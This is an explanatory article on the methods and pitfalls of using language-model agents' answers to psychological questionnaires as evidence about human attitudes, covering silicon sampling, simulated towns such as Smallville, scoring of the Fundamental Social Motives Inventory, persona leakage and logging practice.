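# Language-model agents' answers to psychological questionnaires as evidence about human attitudes

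## What it means to give a psychological questionnaire to a language-model agent

A psychological scale is a fixed set of written statements, or items, that people rate. Researchers use the ratings to turn something they cannot observe directly, such as a fear of infection or a wish for company, into a number they can compare between people. Since about 2022, some researchers have given the same kind of items to large language models, the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT. Usually the researcher instructs the model to answer as a described person, collects from a few dozen to several thousand answers, and treats them as evidence of what people of that description think or how they would react. A set of model answers used in place of a human sample is called a "silicon sample". How well the answers support conclusions about people depends a good deal on how they are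 produced.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where xₙ is the next token and x₁, …, xₙ₋₁ are the tokens before it, called the context. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one after "Can you come", and the reverse after "Can you eat". To produce text, software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again, repeating until it reaches a stopping point.

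A questionnaire item is added to the model's context like any other text. Suppose the context describes a person, asks for a rating from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and ends with the statement "I avoid places and people that might carry diseases". The model assigns probabilities to the numerals 1 to 7, perhaps 0.1 for 5, 0.6 for 6 and 0.3 for 7 (invented figures). The software draws one numeral as the answer, with no stored opinion behind it. A different description changes the probabilities, and a second draw from the same probabilities can give a different answer. Many set-ups also have the model write some reasoning before the numeral, which becomes part of the context and changes the probabilities too.

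A setting called temperature controls how much repeated draws vary. Near zero, the software almost always takes the most probable token; at 0.7, the value Argyle and colleagues used, less likely answers still turn up. The standard silicon-sampling procedure treats each call to the model as one draw from the answers that people matching the description would give, but the spread of repeated draws can differ greatly from the spread of opinion among people. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), an instruction-tuned model (one trained further to follow requests, as chat models are) gave answer A in all 200 repeated calls, which therefore carried about as much information as one call. When asked in a single call to describe the distribution, the same model correctly reported 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B.

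### Personas and agents

The persona is the description that the model receives. It can be very short, or it can contain a whole interview with one person. Argyle and colleagues wrote short personas in the first person, with sentences such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican", and filled in the race, sex, age and views of real survey respondents. Researchers call an agent a digital twin when they build it from one real person's data and mean it to answer as that person would. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines whether results vary with the amount of demographic detail in the persona, the model, the temperature and the way of sampling answers on the scale.

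An agent is more than a persona, because it also has a memory and a situation. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, worked out an influential design. They wrote one paragraph for each character. John Lin, for instance, keeps a pharmacy, lives with his wife and son, and thinks one of his neighbours a kind man. The software splits the paragraph into separate memories and, as the simulation runs, adds a plain sentence for each thing that the agent does or observes. The list soon outgrows what a prompt should hold, so a retrieval step ranks the memories before each decision:

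score = recency + importance + relevance

The program ranks memories by recency, importance and relevance, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gave the memory when it formed, such as 2 for cleaning a room or 8 for asking someone out on a date. Relevance measures how close the memory's text is in meaning to the current situation. The top-ranked memories go into the prompt. Two or three times per simulated day, the model draws broader conclusions, called reflections, from recent memories. It also drafts a plan for each day, and the program stores both reflections and plans as memories.

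An agent therefore consists largely of text, plus rules for choosing which parts of it the model receives. When an agent fills in a questionnaire, the model receives some of that text along with the items and samples its answers as described above. It is convenient to write that an agent "decided" to stay at home, as Park and colleagues do, but they note in a footnote that such wording is shorthand and does not imply human-like agency.

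### From items to a score

A scale usually has several groups of items, or subscales, each meant to measure one characteristic. Some items are worded so that agreeing indicates less of the characteristic. Someone who worries about infection will agree with "I avoid places and people that might carry diseases" and disagree with "When someone near me is sick, it doesn't bother me very much". The researcher reverses the answers to items of the second kind, replacing x with 8 − x if answers run from 1 to 7, and then averages all the items in the subscale to get its score.

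Suppose an agent answers on a 1-to-7 scale, giving 6, 5, 6 and 7 to four forward items and 2 and 3 to two backward ones. The 2 and 3 are reversed to 6 and 5, so the total is 35 and the score is 5.83. A researcher who forgets the reversal gets a total of 29 and a score of 4.83, one point lower. Backward items also offer some protection against agents that agree with everything, since an agent that answered 6 to every item here would score 4.67. A simulation then averages scores over the agents in each run and then over runs, so a single published figure can rest on thousands of draws. If the draws hardly vary, the figure rests on much less evidence than it seems to.

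Psychologists judge such a score by its reliability and its validity. Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated. With people, researchers test it by giving the scale twice or by checking that the items of one subscale rise and fall together. Validity is how far the measurement captures what its makers say it captures. A scale can have high reliability but low validity. In *What are we really measuring?*, Liu (2026) argues that a thermometer works because somebody traced the expansion of mercury to heat, whereas psychologists often establish good statistics for a scale without tracing the answers to the state of mind in question. Liu's example is a widely used questionnaire on avoiding one's own emotions, whose scores correlate strongly with other self-reports of distress but only modestly with avoidance observed in behaviour. With language models, the gap between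 reliability and validity can be even wider, because a model run at a low sampling temperature gives nearly identical answers every time, whatever they mean.

An attitude is a fairly lasting evaluation of something, such as a leaning for or against a policy, a group of people, or a habit. Researchers can't observe attitudes directly, so they infer them from what people say and do. A motive is a related concept, the weight that a goal has for a person. Motive scales rely on the same kind of self-report as attitude scales and raise the same problems of inference.

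### The Fundamental Social Motives Inventory

One such scale is the Fundamental Social Motives Inventory (FSMI), which Neel, Kenrick and colleagues (2016) used in *Individual Differences in Fundamental Social Motives* to study how people differ in what drives their social lives. It is based on the idea that human ancestors repeatedly faced the same social threats and opportunities (violent strangers, contagious illness, the need for allies and mates), and that natural selection left people with distinct motivational systems for dealing with each. The inventory covers seven motives with 66 items, divided equally among 11 subscales. The following table shows one item from each subscale, taken from the samples in Pick, Ko and colleagues (2022), *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves*.

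| Motive | Subscale | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | Self-protection | I think about how to protect myself from dangerous people |
| Disease avoidance | Disease avoidance | I avoid places and people that might carry diseases |
| Affiliation | Group | Getting along with the people around me is a high priority |
| Affiliation | Independence | Having time alone is extremely important to me |
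| Affiliation | Exclusion concern | I would be extremely hurt if a friend excluded me |
| Status | Status | It's important to me that others respect my rank or position |
| Mate seeking | Mate seeking | I am interested in finding a new romantic/sexual partner |
| Mate retention | General | It is important to me that my partner is sexually loyal to me |
| Mate retention | Breakup concern | I often think about whether my partner will leave me |
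| Kin care | Family | Caring for family members is important to me |
| Kin care | Children | Providing for my children is important to me |

It would make no sense to add the three affiliation scores together, because the subscales measure different motives. *What Motives Do People Most Want to Know About* paraphrases the group subscale as the motivation to be included and belong to a group, and exclusion concern as the motivation to avoid rejection, so a person can score high on one and not on the other. A high independence score means that a person wants solitude, which is roughly the opposite of what a high group score means. Pick and colleagues told people without a partner to skip the two mate-retention subscales, and people without children to skip the items on caring for them. Anyone who gives the whole inventory to agents has to specify whether each persona has a partner and children,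 because otherwise the model will in effect invent them in order to answer.

The evidence that the FSMI measures something in people is mostly correlational, and none of it came from language models. Neel and colleagues found that the motives explain differences between people beyond what the Big Five personality traits explain, and that they vary with age, sex and other life circumstances. Pick and colleagues, who collected answers from 15,915 people in 42 countries, note sensible links with personality, such as one between agreeableness and the group motive. Moshkforoush repeated the original study in *Correlations of Fundamental Social Motives with Personality Measures and Life History Variables*, counting a correlation as replicated if, among other conditions, it fell within 0.15 of the first result. By this standard, 40 of 74 correlations with life circumstances replicated. The replication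 had only 34 participants, so it is weak evidence against the inventory, but it illustrates that a human scale's validity comes in degrees and depends on accumulated evidence.

### Describing the model, or standing in for people

A researcher can use an agent's score in two ways. The more modest is to describe the model, such as by reporting that it gives disease-avoidance answers of about 6 under a particular prompt. This requires no human data. It may interest people who build or study such systems, for example because it shows that a chat model leans towards cautious or agreeable answers whatever character it plays.

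More ambitiously, researchers can treat the score as evidence about people, so that the same 6 is taken as evidence that human readers of the same news would also become more anxious about infection. This requires the further assumption that the model's answers vary with persona and situation as human answers do. The assumption may hold for one topic and fail for the next, and the agents' scores alone cannot show which. Most of the methodological trouble in this field comes from this assumption, which is easy to make without noticing because a table of agent scores looks exactly like a table of human ones.

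### From silicon samples to a simulated town

The ambitious use has its best-known early statement in the work of Argyle and colleagues, who introduced the term silicon sampling. Their starting point was a difficulty with the training data. A model such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned from internet text, and the people who write on the internet are no fair cross-section of any country. If V is a vote and B a person's background, the share of votes in a population is

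P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backgrounds B

and the model's own mixture of backgrounds, P(B), is wrong. Argyle and colleagues therefore took the backgrounds from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, and asked the model only for the remaining term, the vote given the background. The correction works as long as the model gets that conditional term right. They called this property algorithmic fidelity: the degree to which the relations among ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in the model mirror those in particular human groups.

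"Out of One, Many" compared GPT-3 with human respondents in three ways. First, GPT-3 and human participants listed words describing Democrats and Republicans, and raters judged 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's to be human work. Second, GPT-3 received up to ten facts about each ANES respondent and completed a sentence about that person's vote for president. Its average probability of a Republican vote was 0.391 in 2012, when 0.404 of respondents reported voting Republican, 0.432 against 0.477 in 2016, and 0.472 against 0.412 in 2020. The correlation between simulated and reported votes, on a measure for yes-or-no variables where 1 is perfect, was at least 0.90 in all three years. Third, GPT-3 received eleven of a respondent's survey answers and predicted the twelfth. The association between pairs of questions was on average only 0.026 weaker in its answers than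 in people's.

These results are strong, but the vote test was fairly easy because the persona stated the respondent's party and ideology, which together predict most American votes. Among pure independents, for whom the party clue is missing, the correlation fell to 0.31, 0.41 and, in 2020, 0.02. Argyle and colleagues attribute this to independents being unpredictable, which is plausible, but it leaves open how much the model adds when the persona doesn't already strongly suggest the answer. They did not expect a simulated person to match the individual behind it. They suggested using silicon samples to try out questions and hypotheses before paying for human participants, in domains where someone has already established fidelity. The low cost makes this appealing, since the model's part of the word-list study cost $29.

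Later evidence is mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies that finds fidelity for some outcomes and distortion of groups for others. It also cites an analysis of the European Social Survey in which simulated and real country averages were essentially uncorrelated (a median of −0.03) until the researcher added a country label to the prompt, which raised the median to 0.52. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested two ways of generating samples with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, and both still diverged meaningfully from the human reference samples.

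Park and colleagues instead wanted to create believable characters, of the kind that might populate a game. They put 25 agents into a simulated town, Smallville, which ran for two days on the model then behind ChatGPT. They told one agent, the café owner Isabella Rodriguez, that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. By the end of the simulation, 13 of the 25 agents had the party in memory, and five of the twelve agents her invitation had reached came to the café. One hundred human judges then ranked answers to interview questions by believability. They ranked answers from agents with the full design above those from stripped-down versions and those that crowd workers had written in character.

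Believability is a weaker standard than accuracy. The judges assessed whether an answer suited the character, and they had no real resident of Smallville to check it against. Park and colleagues also noticed that their agents were too polite and accommodating, probably because the model had been trained to follow instructions. Isabella hardly ever turned down a suggestion for the party, and after enough of them she said she was interested in English literature. This is a minor flaw in a game, but it biases any measurement of how much agents value getting along with others.

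### Why the answers resemble people's

Researchers have offered two explanations for cases where a model's answers look human. The first, the absorbed-opinion explanation, comes from Argyle and colleagues. According to them, a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing has absorbed the patterns of human opinion, including which views go with which backgrounds and with which other views. Giving the model a persona then selects one of the many response patterns it contains.

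The wording explanation assumes less about the model. Items that use related words get related answers, so a model that picks up how the words are related can reproduce the pattern without knowing who holds which opinions. Liu calls the human side of this problem the semantic confound and reports that algorithms trained only on which words occur together have reproduced the response patterns of large surveys on organisational behaviour. If so, some of the patterns in human questionnaire data may themselves come from relations among words. As a rule of thumb, Liu suggests treating a scale with suspicion when such a model can reproduce 80 per cent or more of the variance in its answers.

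The two explanations make different predictions about items that people tend to answer in related ways but that are worded very differently. For example, Americans who want the government to prioritise climate change also tend to think that more guns are bad for society, although the two statements share hardly any vocabulary. Ma and Powell (2025) tested such cases in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* They had 376 US adults rate 64 statements on a wide range of topics and calculated the correlation between ratings for each of the 2,016 pairs. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a person's rating of one statement and asked it to predict that person's rating of another. The correlations implied by the model's predictions matched the human ones closely (r = 0.80), and the match was only slightly weaker for pairs with dissimilar wording (r = 0.77).

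That is good evidence that surface wording cannot fully explain the model's estimates. Wording still had some effect, as GPT-4o tended to overestimate the connection between statements that sounded more alike than people's answers warranted, and to underestimate it when they sounded less alike than the answers warranted. The model also exaggerated the strength of the correlations. Human correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, with most near the middle, while the model's clustered near −1 and 1, as if everyone held perfectly consistent views. Its predictions for individuals were useful but far from exact. Given three or eight of a person's other answers, it picked the right one of five options 40 to 45 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent by chance and at most 50 per cent for a statistical model fitted to the human data.

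This result applies only partly to scales such as the FSMI. Ma and Powell chose their statements for variety, whereas the six items of an FSMI subscale are meant to ask about one thing in slightly different words. Within a subscale, the wording explanation could therefore account for nearly all of the agreement between an agent's answers, even if the absorbed-opinion explanation is right about attitudes in general.

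### Infected Smallville

In *Infected Smallville*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined the simulated town with the questionnaire to test the behavioural immune system, the theory that people detect and avoid sources of infection before any germ reaches the body, for instance by keeping away from crowds after news of an outbreak. Testing this in a real town would mean frightening its inhabitants, so the team used Park and colleagues' 25 agents, now running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and again built the story around Isabella's party.

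Each simulation covered two days. The first, 13 February, was the same for both conditions, and the simulation split just before midnight. In one branch the agents read a newspaper article on a swine flu epidemic, then revised their plans for the next day. The article reported that a quarter of hospital patients had needed intensive care, that healthy people made up nearly half of the cases, and that people without symptoms might be infectious. In the other branch the agents planned the next day without an article. The two planning prompts also differed in some other ways. Choi and colleagues ran three pairs of simulations. The agents could communicate only face to face. When two of them met, the model rated the likelihood of a conversation from 0 to 10, and the program converted the rating into a probability and used it to decide at random whether they talked.

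At the end of 14 February the agents answered selected FSMI items, from the disease-avoidance subscale and the three affiliation subscales, on the usual scale from 1 to 7. In the first run the team added a third branch, with an article about type 2 diabetes in place of the one on swine flu, to see whether any alarming health news would have the same effect. The main results, as means over runs except in the last column, were these:

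| Measure on 14 February | Swine flu article | No article | Diabetes article (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease avoidance | 6.26 | 3.48 | 3.29 |
| Affiliation: group | 6.10 | 6.29 | 6.41 |
| Affiliation: independence | 3.39 | 3.11 | 2.99 |
| Affiliation: exclusion concern | 4.06 | 4.04 | 4.04 |
| Agents at the party | 1.33 | 7.33 | 7 |
| Conversations in the town | 73.67 | 142.67 | 148 |
| Minutes per agent in cafés, shops, park and bar | 30.11 | 112.65 | 98.43 |

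(The published mean is 6.26, but the three run scores average 6.22.) The behavioural effect is large and in the direction the theory predicts. Conversations fell by nearly half, and the chance of starting one dropped about twice as much between strangers as between acquaintances. The party figures call for more caution because Isabella postponed the party in two of the three swine flu runs. The low attendance under swine flu therefore reflects her plan more than it reflects two dozen agents separately deciding to stay away.

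The results clearly describe the model under these prompts. Choi and colleagues also present the simulation as a way to run preliminary tests of hypotheses about human psychology, though they acknowledge that agents are not equivalent to human participants and that models of this kind do not fully capture how people respond to changes in survey questions.

The questionnaire answers are less independent of the behaviour than they appear in the table. The scale was part of the interviews, in which the larger model, GPT-4.1, answered from a prompt containing up to 1,000 of the agent's memory entries. By that time, the memories of an agent in the swine flu branch included plans and actions that the smaller model had written in response to the article. When asked about the party, one agent answered that it had stayed at home to avoid infection. A high score on items about avoiding infection is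 therefore close to a summary of the day's log. A human participant would also remember the day, but from having lived through it rather than from entries written by another system.

Agents talked half as much and spent about a quarter of the time in public places, but their affiliation scores, which measure their stated wish to belong to a group, fell by only 0.19 points on a seven-point scale. Choi and colleagues infer that the agents put avoiding disease ahead of company. That is a reasonable reading, since people can also value friends as much as ever and stay at home during an epidemic. But the wording explanation fits just as well. On that explanation, the agents' memories were full of infection and had little about whether being part of a group matters, so their answers changed on the infection items and stayed as the persona had set them on the group items.

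The diabetes branch rules out the simplest version of the wording explanation, in which any mention of illness raises the disease-avoidance score. The diabetes article used nearly the same sentences about intensive care and deaths, but the score was slightly lower than with no article. The answers evidently depended on contagion. However, the branch ran only once, and a model can learn from an encyclopaedia that diabetes is not contagious without learning anything about how frightened people behave.

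## Setting up the agents and giving them the scale

An agent's rating depends on everything in the model's context when it receives a questionnaire item, and on how the software turns the model's output into a number. The researcher chooses both before collecting data. The field has no standard procedure yet, so two careful teams can set up the same study differently and get different scores.

### What goes into the persona

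Personas made from demographic facts are the easiest to build, because the facts are already available from a census or survey. They also let the researcher match the agents to a known population, but the model has to fill in the rest of the person. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, measured how much extra detail helps. They started from 263 Lithuanian employees who had rated 68 items about their work, and had 37 models answer as 100 of these people. They then scored how closely each model's data resembled the human data, from 0 to 1, combining several statistical properties. A full profile of job and background raised the score by 0.18 on average over no profile, but the score did not rise with every added detail. It was 0.67 with gender and age alone, 0.61 when job role and education were added, and 0.70 with the full profile.

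A respondent's past answers give the model more information about that individual. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) compares personas made of background variables only, personas with a structured summary of the respondent's survey history, and personas that also include the earlier answers most closely related to the question. It also has a baseline worth copying, in which the model answers each question 500 times with no persona. Without this, a researcher cannot tell what the persona contributed.

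An interview gives an agent more detail about a person than a list of demographics does and is more likely to cover the subject of the scale, but it requires a long conversation for each agent. Choi and colleagues cite work in which agents built from interviews reproduced people's answers to a large US survey with a reported accuracy of about 85 per cent.

A researcher also has to decide how to choose each agent's attributes. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attributes picked by the model predicted survey answers no better than attributes picked from human survey data. The researcher can therefore use the human data and state the reason for each choice.

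Facts copied from a survey file into a persona can be misleading. In the European Social Survey, interviewers ask whether children have ever lived in the household only if none live there now. For everyone else, the file contains "Not applicable", which means that the person lives with children. Suchecki and Florès note in *Answering the persona, not the person* that this label went unexplained into 4,833 of their 14,000 personas.

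A persona adds information to the context but does not remove what the model already knows. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, call this knowledge leakage. They compared ratings of real items and paired "twin" items, and for favourable items the gap persisted even when the prompt said that the persona knew little or nothing. A Smallville agent who reads about swine flu has a similar problem, since the model playing the agent was probably trained on a good deal of text about the 2009 epidemic.

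### When the persona already contains the answer

The more a persona's description overlaps with the scale's questions, the more the agent's answers repeat what the researcher wrote into the persona. To measure this effect, Suchecki and Florès built each of their 14,000 personas from one real respondent, 500 from each of 28 countries. A persona listed 31 facts: the country, nine facts about the person's situation, and 21 personal values, each with the person's own rating, such as "Caring for nature and the environment: Like me". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then answered 15 other questions from the survey, on subjects such as trust, immigration, climate and religion. Each call contained one persona and one question, with no conversation history.

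For every question, they fitted a regression that predicted the answers from the 31 facts, once for the humans and once for each model. To put the results on a common scale they calculated

explained variation = R² × (variance of the model's answers ÷ variance of the human answers)

where R² is the share of a source's own variance that the facts predict in respondents held out of the fitting. For humans the second factor is 1. Averaged over the 15 questions, it came to 0.192 for the human respondents, against 0.617 for Gemini's answers and 0.468 for those of GPT-5-mini. The same facts thus produced 3.2 and 2.4 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's.

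Much of the excess came from values close in meaning to the question. When the question was about personal responsibility for reducing climate change, the rating for "caring for nature" accounted for 62 per cent of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers and 54 per cent of Gemini's. It accounted for only 25 per cent of the predictable part of the humans' answers, less than their country did. When the question was whether children should learn obedience, the persona produced more variation in each model's answers (about 1.22) than there was in total among people's answers.

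Careless survey answers are unlikely to explain the whole gap between how well regressions fit people and how well they fit GPT-5-mini. Suchecki and Florès calculated that, for the typical question, noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation in human answers to close the gap, which is hard to believe of a well-run survey.

A regression cannot prove that the model used a particular fact, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 1,000 of the personas and GPT-5-mini. When they deleted the three most influential facts for each question, the explained variation fell from 0.427 to 0.230. Keeping the three lines but replacing their values with "not recorded" gave 0.219, so the shorter prompt did not cause the drop. About 53 per cent of answers changed after the deletion, compared with 29.5 per cent between identical calls. The answers also became more uniform, with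 the most common option's share rising from 45 to 55 per cent. The model still gave firm answers, with no sign in its output that information was missing.

The size of the effect may be partly due to the prompt, because the values always came directly before the question and Suchecki and Florès did not vary the order. But the mechanism applies to any persona. If a description calls someone "outgoing, loves company", a high score on the FSMI's group subscale mostly repeats the description.

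During a simulation, the software writes such descriptions itself. In the third swine flu run of Infected Smallville, Isabella's status for 14 February was written before the day began. It described her as concerned about the epidemic and its effect on community health, which is nearly the same concern that a disease-avoidance item measures.

A sensible precaution is to compare the persona with the scale and mark every sentence that a reader could use to answer an item. The researcher can then delete those sentences, or run the study with and without them and report both results. If the sentences have to stay because the agents should differ on a trait the scale measures, their scores on that trait show only that the model followed the persona.

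The same applies to instructions. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved its agents' match with human studies by telling them to weigh privacy costs against benefits under limited attention, as theories of privacy behaviour say people do. Such instructions are reasonable for forecasting, but they would make a test of those theories circular.

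### One item per request, or the whole scale

If each request contains one item, only the persona and that item can influence the answer, but the 66-item FSMI then takes 66 calls per agent, each repeating the persona. Sending the whole scale at once takes one call and is more like the booklet a person fills in, but every rating becomes context for the next. If the model answers 6 to "I avoid places and people that might carry diseases", that 6 is part of the text it uses to predict its next rating. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė hypothesize that a model that settles on a number early reuses it for items with similar wording. If so, the items of a subscale will agree partly because the model repeats its earlier ratings, and the reliability statistics will be too high.

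Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested, with five models and 30 respondents, whether to give all the questionnaires in one call or split them up. Using a separate call for each questionnaire moved subscale means by 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations on average from the single-call results. Using a separate call for each subscale moved them by up to 1.26 standard deviations, in Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. They conclude that splitting makes the persona less consistent, and prefer the single call. But these figures measure distance from the single-call answers, not from human answers, so they show that the choice matters but not which option is closer to people.

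Asking each question in a separate call does not make the answers independent. Suchecki and Florès did this, but the shared persona still linked the models' answers to the 15 questions, which formed only about five independent patterns, compared with nearly ten in people.

Some researchers simulate several respondents in one request. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, told each model to imagine a group of security experts and to number each expert's answers. This saves calls and may lead the model to give the experts different answers. But the first expert's answers are in the context when the model generates the second's, so six experts generated this way are not six independent samples.

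### Memory, and the moment of asking

A simulated agent can answer a questionnaire from its persona alone, in a fresh context, or from its persona and accumulated memories. A fresh context suits a study of how the model plays a given character. If the study is about how events in the simulation affected the agents, the prompt has to include their memories, because the model has no other record of those events. The difference between an agent's scores with and without its memories shows how much the memories contributed.

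In Park and colleagues' original design, the software retrieved a few relevant memories before an interview and summarised them. Choi and colleagues found that this often left out critical information, so they placed up to 1,000 raw memories in the prompt next to the interview questions. They do not print the prompt for the scale, so another team could not reproduce exactly how they gave it to the agents.

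The agents completed the scale before the open interview. This order protected the scale, because only agents in the swine flu branch had to say how they felt about the epidemic and what precautions they had taken. Nearly all the published replies call the epidemic a concern. If the interview had come first and stayed in the context, only that branch would have rated the infection items right after writing such a reply. The order protects the interviews less. If the ratings were still in the context, replies about health and safety could partly echo the items, and would be weak confirmation of the scores.

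The agents answered the scale at the end of 14 February, after a day of staying at home and sanitising their hands, so the score mixes the effect of reading the article with the effect of that day. Software can separate the two, which is impossible with people. A program can save the state of the town, question a copy of each agent and discard the copy, so that the original never remembers the questionnaire. It could do this on the evening of 13 February before the agents read the article, again just after they read it, and a third time the next night. If the program instead stores the answers as memories, the agents' later plans may draw on them.

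### From the model's output to a rating

Researchers can get a rating from a model by reading the probabilities it assigns to the options as its next token, or by making it choose one option in a fixed format, with or without written reasoning first. They can also have it state a percentage for every option, or let it answer freely and then have a model convert the text into a rating. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight versions of these methods across 32 million simulated answers, using ten open-weight models and four surveys of political attitudes in the US and Germany.

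The table shows how consistently the larger models answered when only the labels or the order of the options changed. The measure is Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Method | What the software records | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | The probability of each option | 0.27 |
| Fixed-format choice | One option | 0.74 |
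| Reasoning, then choice | A written reason and one option | 0.69 |
| Stated distribution | A percentage for every option | 0.60 |
| Free text, then conversion | An open answer, rated in a second call | 0.76 |

Next-token probabilities can give the whole distribution of ratings in one call. With the invented probabilities used earlier (0.1 for a rating of 5, 0.6 for 6 and 0.3 for 7), the expected rating is 0.1 × 5 + 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 6.2, without any sampling. But a chat model may begin its answer with "My answer is" instead of a rating, and some providers reveal only the 20 most likely tokens. Ahnert and colleagues advise against the method.

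Fixed-format choice predicted individual votes best, scoring 0.15 to 0.24 higher than next-token probabilities on a 0-to-1 accuracy measure. On the seven US questions with five-point answers, which most resemble FSMI items, its gain was a negligible 0.015, and reasoning first did somewhat better at 0.052. The stated distribution was best on average at matching the spread of answers within groups of people. So a researcher who needs one rating per agent can start with a fixed-format choice, and one who needs the spread should also ask for a distribution. *QSTN* (2025) describes software that offers all these families of method, which makes it easy to compare two of them.

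Written reasoning is appealing because it leaves a record of why the agent gave a particular rating. Choi and colleagues added it to almost every step of their simulation and report that individual outputs improved substantially. The evidence for questionnaires is weaker. Ahnert and colleagues found that reasoning did not consistently bring answers closer to people's. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė raised the reasoning effort of six models from minimal to high, the answers became more like the human data for three models and less like it for the other three. Reasoning also becomes context for the rating, so an agent that has just written about protecting its neighbours will probably rate the infection items to match.

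### Refusals and unreadable answers

Some outputs contain no usable rating, and the plan should cover how to handle them. Suchecki and Florès accepted an answer only if it matched one of the options, allowing for a leading number or an unambiguous abbreviation, and treated everything else as missing. They lost 19 of 420,000 answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė repaired small format errors, moved out-of-range values to the nearest valid one, and repeated failed calls with the faulty answer and a stricter reminder added. Repeating a call saves data, but the agent then answers in a different context from agents whose first answer was valid. Changing a 9 to a 7 because 7 is the nearest valid value invents an answer, so it is safer to record the 9 and count it as missing.

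Automatically repairing invalid output can do more damage in a simulation than in a survey. Before Choi and colleagues forced the model to answer in a fixed structure, its output was often invalid, and the program substituted a default action such as visiting the park. Time in the park counted towards their measure of sociability, so a formatting error could have made an agent seem more sociable.

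A forced format has the opposite drawback of not letting agents decline to answer. Giarimpampa and colleagues added "I'd rather not say" and "I don't know" to their choice questions. The FSMI needs at least a "does not apply" option for agents without a partner or children.

### Published scales and selected items

Neel and colleagues published the FSMI in 2016, and later papers reprint some of its items, so a current model may well have been trained on it. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested whether their models could recall the questionnaire in their own study word for word. The models recalled at most 4.7 per cent of items, and recall was unrelated to how human the answers looked. This eases the concern about memorised wording, but a model can recognise what a scale measures, and what psychologists expect it to show, without reciting an item. The model in Infected Smallville may also have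 been trained on the results of a 2011 experiment on disease threat, from which the team adapted the study's newspaper article.

A researcher can reduce the risk by leaving the hypothesis and the names of the scale and its subscales out of the prompt, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did. The researcher can also ask the model, in a separate session, to identify the scale from two items and say how a frightened person would score. If the model can do both, the researcher should add newly written items on the same subject and check whether the results change.

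Choi and colleagues used only some of the 66 FSMI items. Leaving out whole subscales that are irrelevant, such as mate retention, does little harm. Dropping items within a subscale is riskier, because the published reliability figures and human averages are for all six items, and because the dropped items may be the reversed ones, which help to expose an agent that agrees with everything. Researchers should therefore list the items they used, but Choi and colleagues print only a few examples.

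### Recording the model

A product name such as "GPT-4.1" can cover more than one version of a model, and providers change or withdraw versions. Choi and colleagues give only product names. Suchecki and Florès recorded a dated version, gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, and the days on which they collected each part of the data. They also checked for drift by asking the full-persona questions again for the masking experiment. The new answers matched the original ones in 69.9 per cent of cases, about the same as the 70.5 per cent for repeated identical calls, so the model had evidently not changed.

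The log should contain both the settings requested and the settings actually used. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė requested a temperature of 0.7, but some models ran at their provider's default, and some services ignored the reasoning-effort setting without any warning. Four models were also no longer available to them for a later part of the study.

### A worked set-up for disease avoidance

Suppose a researcher wants to repeat the Smallville measurement for the six disease-avoidance items, with one item per call. The prompt for one agent and one item could have these parts:

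| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Persona | Latoya Williams, 25, digital photographer, shares a house with four other artists; organised, logical, attentive |
| Memories | Entries stored up to the chosen moment, in order of time; left out in the persona-only version |
| Task | Answer as this person would this evening |
| Scale | 1 = strongly disagree to 7 = strongly agree, or "cannot say" |
| Item | When someone near me is sick, it doesn't bother me very much |
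| Format | One field, holding a whole number from 1 to 7 or "cannot say" |

The persona does not mention health or caution. It goes in the instructions, separate from the item and the answer options, as in the template in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026). The researcher can then remove it for a no-persona baseline without changing the rest of the prompt. With 25 agents, six items, two branches and three runs, the design needs 900 calls, or 1,800 with the persona-only version.

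The sample item is reverse-scored. If Latoya answers 2, the scoring program converts it to 8 − 2 = 6, which is consistent with a 6 on "I avoid places and people that might carry diseases". If she answers 6 to both, the reversed item becomes 2, and the four-point gap shows that she agreed with two nearly opposite statements. The subscale score is the mean of the six ratings after reversal.

Reverse-scoring should be done in the scoring program, using the published key, and never in the prompt. To test the program, the researcher can enter a seven for all six items. If the key reverses k of them, the mean score must be 7 − k, and a score of 7 means the program skipped the reversal. The researcher also decides beforehand how many missing answers to allow per score, for instance one in six.

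For every call, the log should hold:

- the dated model version, the provider, the time, and the settings requested and used;
- the run, branch, agent and moment in the simulation;
- the complete prompt as sent, including the memories selected and any earlier items;
- the raw output, the rating extracted from it, and the number of attempts;
- the version of the scoring key and program.

Researchers discard the raw output more often than any other part of the record, but it is the only part that lets someone else correct a parsing or scoring mistake without rerunning the simulation.

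## Repeating the simulation and separating the sources of variation

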